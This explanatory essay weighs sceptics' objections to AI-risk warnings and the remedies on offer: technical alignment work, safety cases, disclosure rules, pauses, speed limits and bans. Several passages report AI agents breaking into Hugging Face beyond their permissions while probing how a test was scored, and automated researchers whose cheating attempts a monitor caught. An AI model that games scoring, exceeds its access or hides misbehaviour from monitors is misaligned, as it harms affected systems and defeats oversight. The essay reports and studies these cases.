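Many sceptics accept that the break-ins happened but dispute what they mean. In Thierer's view, a system had done what people directed it to do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face breach and reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test was scored. A sceptic can reasonably conclude that the test was badly secured and that ordinary engineering could fix it. The finding is also compatible with the more worried view that the agents did real damage without any hostile purpose, and that more capable agents could do the same on a larger scale.

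The break-ins also give no basis for estimating a probability, which Narayanan and Kapoor found missing. Records of small incidents could eventually show how often agents exceed their permissions. Asteroid scientists can extrapolate from small impacts to large ones because physics connects the two, but nobody knows how the number of minor AI incidents relates to the chance of a catastrophe. Some sceptics doubt that today's methods lead to the feared systems. The AI researcher Yann LeCun calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). If he is right, the worst warnings are premature, although existing models could still do serious harm to computer networks.

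Other sceptics distrust the people giving the warnings. A company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, which may attract customers and investors. Hiscott describes a cynical view in which AI executives exaggerate the risks, and how hard they are to deal with, to present themselves as the only people who can solve the problem. Regulators would then depend on the companies for advice. Strict rules might also hurt small competitors more than large companies, so some people were understandably suspicious when OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation in September 2026.

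This suspicion is reasonable, but a commercial motive explains what a company says better than it explains actions that lose the company money. A company that shelves a finished model gives up sales, which is hard to explain as advertising, although outsiders cannot easily tell how close the model was to being ready or how much money the company lost. Not everyone who warns about AI sells it, and commercial interest is just as good a reason to doubt a company that says there is little to worry about. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta also sells AI, implied in September 2026 that the industry did not need to slow down.

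A company's own statements are weak evidence of either risk or safety unless an independent reviewer can check them against its test results and incident records. The White House accord provides for outside auditors, but a company that later refuses to let them in would not be breaking the law.

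## What remedies can those who warn about AI offer?

People who warn about advanced AI often hear that they have no solution. This is true of the worst danger, because nobody knows how to ensure that a system far more capable than people will do what its makers intend. A common reply compares AI safety researchers to climate scientists in the 1970s and 1980s. Those scientists knew little about batteries, power electronics or steelmaking, and nobody could reasonably have expected them to design today's energy technology. Developing it took trillions of dollars and millions of careers, and engineers are still working on cement, steel and shipping fuel.

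The reply is right that a warning can be sound even if the person who gives it has no remedy. But it relies on hindsight, because the climate scientists of 1979 did not know that solar panels would become cheap. Their example also does not show that researchers will learn to control advanced AI.

### How far the climate comparison goes

The researchers who warn about AI believe they have far less time than climate scientists did. In 1979 Jule Charney and his colleagues thought carbon dioxide might double by about 2030, half a century later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. If he is even roughly right, a remedy is less likely to arrive in time, which strengthens the case for interim measures. A slow search like the one for cheap solar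 power would also be a poor model.

Climate scientists also had a physical theory, from which they could estimate both the warming and the effect of burning less fuel. AI researchers have only personal estimates of the risk. According to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade above 10 percent, while Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70 percent without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. The lack of a theory weakens the warning, and it also weakens the case for particular remedies, because nobody can calculate how much of the risk a proposed measure would remove.

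Unlike the climate scientists, who did not run oil companies, many of those who warn about AI build it. Vice President JD Vance answered them bluntly: "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." That is a fair point, though the usual defence is that competitors would carry on. In this respect AI companies are more like DuPont than Charney. In 1986 DuPont wanted limits on CFCs that would also bind its European rivals. But DuPont was developing substitutes, and AI companies have nothing comparable to sell instead.

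What these people offer consists of technical work on the systems, rules that produce evidence, and ways to slow or stop development.

### What technical work can fix

Developers can train a model to stop an unwanted behavior, limit the files and tools it can use, or require a person to approve its riskier actions. But restrictions also make a system less useful. In *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*, Scribner (2026) notes that an AI agent is more valuable with access to emails and the internet, while AI companies say each added permission can increase the risk of unintended actions.

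*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an experiment from an Anthropic fellowship programme in which AI agents did the safety research. The study covered ten alignment failures, which are behaviours that depart from what a model's developers or users want. They included deception, flattery, giving in to disguised harmful requests, and exploiting flaws in how a task is scored.

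Five agents running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. The score measured how much of the distance to perfect behaviour the training had covered:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

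If a model is honest in 40 percent of tests and training raises that to 91 percent, the training has closed 85 percent of the gap to full honesty. Chen and his colleagues combined the results of several tests so that an agent scored zero if any one result failed to improve. They also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at general tasks and kept one test hidden from the agents.

The top method improved the model's behaviour on the hidden test for all ten failures. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and Anthropic reports that they closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. Experienced human researchers submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is not quite fair, because the humans could not test and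 revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human researcher, so using agents could be very useful even if each idea were somewhat worse.

Anthropic also asked a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, to improve an early version of Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its safety training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. This is encouraging for people who hope weaker models can help align stronger ones.

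Chen and colleagues' experiment covered only failures that a test can detect. It left out problems such as supervising a system more capable than its supervisors, or finding out what a model knows but does not reveal. People might not notice an automated researcher's mistakes on those problems. Anthropic has begun work on one of them. Its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks how anyone will align models that are smarter than people, the kind of system that the most serious warnings are about.

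The automated researchers also need supervision. A monitor, also a copy of Opus 4.8, found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most attempts because the model's misbehaviour still tends to show up in its written reasoning, but says this might not be true of future models. The company did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

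Even a large improvement may not be enough when many agents work at once. If 1,000 agents each had an independent 0.1 percent chance of starting an attack, there would be about a 63 percent chance that at least one did. Agents that work together may not act independently. Researchers writing on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* found that teams of agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were working as a group, so good results from small models tested one at a time are weak evidence about whether it could happen again.

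### Making developers prove safety

A safety case can require a developer to explain why a system is safe enough, though it does not in itself make the system safer. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define safety cases in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to the most advanced AI, and covers decisions to develop a system as well as to release it.

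For example, a company might argue that its model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, and support this with tests by outside biologists. If the model can help, the company would have to show that its safeguards stop people from getting that help, and that no one could steal the model and remove the safeguards. A reviewer could challenge each step of the argument. The method is weaker for a model that can detect when it is being tested.

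If the law required a convincing safety case before development, a company would need a workable way to control its system before building it, and governments would no longer have to wait for a remedy before restricting the company. This approach suits a hazard that its makers understand best, but whether it works depends on who judges the safety case.

Technical work does not meet the strictest version of the remedy requirement, which demands a complete fix. It meets the milder version for many everyday failures, since good evidence shows that training reduces them. For systems more capable than people, nobody knows how likely it is to succeed. On the demand that those who give the warning also supply the remedy, AI companies are doing some of the work, and Anthropic has published its research software for others to use.

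### Fifteen ways to produce evidence

A government can also require developers to produce information while the search for a remedy continues. This is process regulation, like a rule that food packets must list their nutritional content, whereas a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation. Casper and colleagues propose fifteen process measures for AI, in roughly four groups.

| Purpose | Measures |
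|---|---|
| Build public expertise | A government institute that studies AI risks and evaluates systems |
| Show what developers are building | Registration of advanced systems; a description of each system and its intended uses; records of computing power |
| Show how developers handle risk | Internal risk assessments; independent risk assessments; plans to reduce risks; monitoring after release; a description of security measures; a record of any shutdown procedures |
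| Make the information usable | Access to documents for the authorities and, with redactions, the public; comparison of developers' documents in court; labels on AI-generated content; protection for whistleblowers; incident reports |

None of these measures depends on which AI risk turns out to be most serious. They require less than their names may suggest. The measure on shutdown, for instance, would require a developer to document whether it has a procedure for shutting down its systems, while the AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to keep the technical means to do so.

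Casper and colleagues expect these documents to change behaviour as well as inform officials. Lawyers sometimes advise companies not to write about dangers in their products, because an opponent could use what they write in court. Companies therefore have a reason not to record a danger unless the law requires it. If every developer had to keep records that a court could compare, a careless company would find it harder to claim that it had acted as any sensible developer would. This is plausible, but nobody has tried the full system with AI.

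In February 2025, by their count, the European Union had adopted nine of the fifteen measures in full and five in part. The United States, Britain and Canada had each fully adopted only one, a government institute. California has since adopted several of the others in SB 53. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices fit California's law and the European code of practice.

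Critics object that fifteen sets of duties would be a heavy burden. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers had already publicly promised to do the most demanding parts, such as risk assessments. That is a good answer for OpenAI or Google but not for a smaller company that has made no such promise. The objection that disclosure will lead to overreach is weaker, since a legislature would still have to vote for any stricter rules.

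A bigger problem may be that companies can satisfy the rules without becoming safer. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports audited risk reports but doubts that anyone could write a reporting rule that is hard for a determined company to game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law while keeping its own separate policy.

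One partial remedy is embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. Six METR researchers have had such access at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Mowshowitz calls the commitment excellent but says that AI companies have not given evaluators everything they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

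Evidence-seeking rules are a partial fix and are presented as one. Whether they meet the milder version of the remedy requirement depends on whether "helping" means helping a government understand the risk or reducing the risk itself. They have a good chance of doing the first and a less certain chance of doing the second. But the list is specific enough to turn into a bill, so legislators can't object that they have been given nothing to act on.

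### The pause letter and the letter about tools

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading company did. More than 1,100 people, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, had signed the letter by the time ITPro published *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development*.

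Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what researchers would do with the extra time. Models then were too weak to show most of the behaviour that worries people now, whereas current ones give researchers plenty to study. In effect, he expects anyone proposing a pause to say how the time would be used, which is a mild and reasonable form of the remedy requirement. The biologists' halt in 1974 worked partly because they had a conference to prepare and guidelines to write.

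But some useful work did not depend on powerful models. In 2023, researchers could have developed ways to check whether companies were keeping to an agreement, and governments could have decided who would enforce it. Three years later, people inside the industry complained that this work had not been done.

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Amodei was among them. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", as quoted by Fortune (2026), and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not call for a stop or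 a pause.

The signatories admitted that they had no remedy and asked for help making one. That would probably have satisfied Aaron Wildavsky, but not anyone who demands a finished remedy. The request also commits a government to little, since it could pay for the tools and still decide never to use them.

The lead lawmakers behind what they called the three strongest state AI safety laws did not want to wait for the tools. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they urged the companies to agree immediately on a way to pace development together.

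### A speed limit

In September 2026 Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading company would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed to admit evaluators too. Musk endorsed Amodei's call, but later said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would reduce misuse by customers but would not prevent accidents inside a company, where the Hugging Face breach began.

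*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that build their successors, and a broader duty to pace development. The speed limit, the most novel element, would bar the most advanced new models from improving the abilities of future models for 60 to 90 days, so that people could study each new model first. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version that exempts safety research, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

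The wait is meant to stop AI from speeding up its own development. Suppose an AI model can build a better successor in 30 days, and each new model takes half as long to build as the one before. Ten generations would take about 60 days. With a 60-day wait between generations, they would take about 600 days, and with a 14-day wait, about 186. Real progress would not be this regular, and companies could keep using older models during the wait, so the actual delay would probably be smaller. Still, the rule has the advantage of having little effect while AI contributes little to its own development, and more as that contribution grows.

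Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. But the Bulgarian news site Actualno reports that the company had released two new frontier models earlier in November, the month it went public. Google had released four since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker. So far, talk of pacing has not obviously slowed companies' releases.

### Bills to ban superintelligence

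Others want to ban the most dangerous systems. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 50,000 people had signed the statement when the Center for AI Safety reported on it. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban in the United States, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed one in Britain, according to Common Dreams.

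Sobel's bill defines superintelligence as "a system that could disempower state authorities". An inspector would probably struggle to apply this definition to an unfinished system. A biologist can recognise a plan to make a mirror bacterium, but a company might not know that its next model met Sobel's definition until after training it. A limit on computing power would be easier to enforce, though it might stop harmless systems and miss dangerous ones that fell below it.

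The American government has shown that it can stop a model quickly. In June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic take two models offline. Access returned after several weeks, in one case with added safeguards. Officials could do this without a general solution to AI risk. But they were restricting identified products from one American company, which is much easier than preventing a kind of system from being built anywhere.

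A worldwide ban that held would remove the danger from superintelligence, so in principle it could meet even the strictest version of the remedy requirement. But a remedy must also be known to work and have acceptable drawbacks. Nobody has shown that a ban would hold, and people disagree about its drawbacks because advanced AI might cure diseases as well as cause disasters. A speed limit would have smaller drawbacks but leave some of the danger in place. It could meet the milder version of the requirement if governments could check compliance, which is very uncertain for now.

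### Competition, cheating and large companies

Many American politicians object that slowing down would hand the lead to China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that rushing regulation through would mean losing the race, and President Trump said that "whoever wins with AI wins". The objection is strong against a long halt that binds only American companies. Amodei himself says that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 60-day wait delayed each new generation of American models by the full 60 days, and Chinese companies did not wait, the lead would be gone after three to six generations.

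Amodei's answer is to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and to make American models harder to steal or copy, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. This may protect America's lead, but it makes cooperation harder, because a government is unlikely to welcome an agreement that its rival describes as a way to stay ahead. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's September proposal an attempt to uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony".

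Neither point is a reason to reject research, disclosure or incident reports, which hardly slow anyone down. Being first is also worth little if the developer cannot control what it has built. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favour a pause that included every relevant country. The question is useful for anyone who raises China as an objection, because the answer would show whether they oppose any pause or only a unilateral one.

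Companies within one country face a similar problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares them to players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each player does better by cheating. An agreement needs a way to catch cheats, though it need not catch them all. Suppose a company gains 10 by cheating unnoticed and loses 30 if caught. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of being caught is above 25 percent. But if cheating unnoticed would win the race and gain the company 1,000, the chance must be above 97 percent. Verification is therefore hardest when companies or countries believe that the winner will take everything.

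Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, would require developers to post details of their training runs in a public database, so that academics, auditors and competitors could look for problems. It would be much harder for a company to deceive people this way than in a yearly report. Foreign competitors would also see what American companies are doing, so a confidential version might be easier to adopt.

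Other critics think the large AI companies want rules that protect them from competition. *National Review* suspected that the companies would benefit if the government turned them into "virtual utilities". Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that if rules were aimed only at developers who can afford many lawyers, those developers could write the rules and shut others out. He also asked who would restrain the officials with power over AI.

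Exempting small companies protects most start-ups, but not those that hope to catch up with the leaders, so this objection is at least partly right. But Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he says that obeying a federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that mainly wanted protection would probably ask for the opposite. Legislators can also reduce the danger by not letting the leading companies draft the details, and by giving officials narrow powers that courts can review.

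### What became of a promise to pause

A conditional promise, or if-then commitment, seems to avoid many of these difficulties. A company continues its work for now but promises to stop if its models become dangerous before it has adequate safeguards, so the company gives up little until then. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes company policies that set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards prove insufficient.

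Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, was the best-known promise of this kind. The company rewrote it in February 2026, dropping its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Amodei says the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom have such a lead.

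One weakness of the old promise was that Anthropic could rewrite it. Another was that Anthropic alone would bear the losses from stopping while its competitors continued. Anthropic could reasonably argue that stopping alone would do little for safety, but that was just as true when it made the promise.

Even after dropping the promise, Anthropic slowed some of its work later in the year. It paused its riskier training environments in the summer, then delayed its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei says it will extend the delay if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January. But outsiders cannot rely on restraint that a company may abandon when a competitor releases something better, and six weeks is a short time for a problem that researchers have worked on for years.

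A law could also bind competitors, which would remove the company's best reason for breaking its commitments. Congress had not passed one by early December 2026. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that the prospects may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers, though Trump could still veto a bill.

Amodei has made another conditional promise, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He does not say what evidence would persuade the company of that, and Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei expects the company to notice in time. The promise would be of little use to a legislator unless it specified the test results or incidents that would trigger it, and unless someone outside Anthropic decided whether they had occurred.
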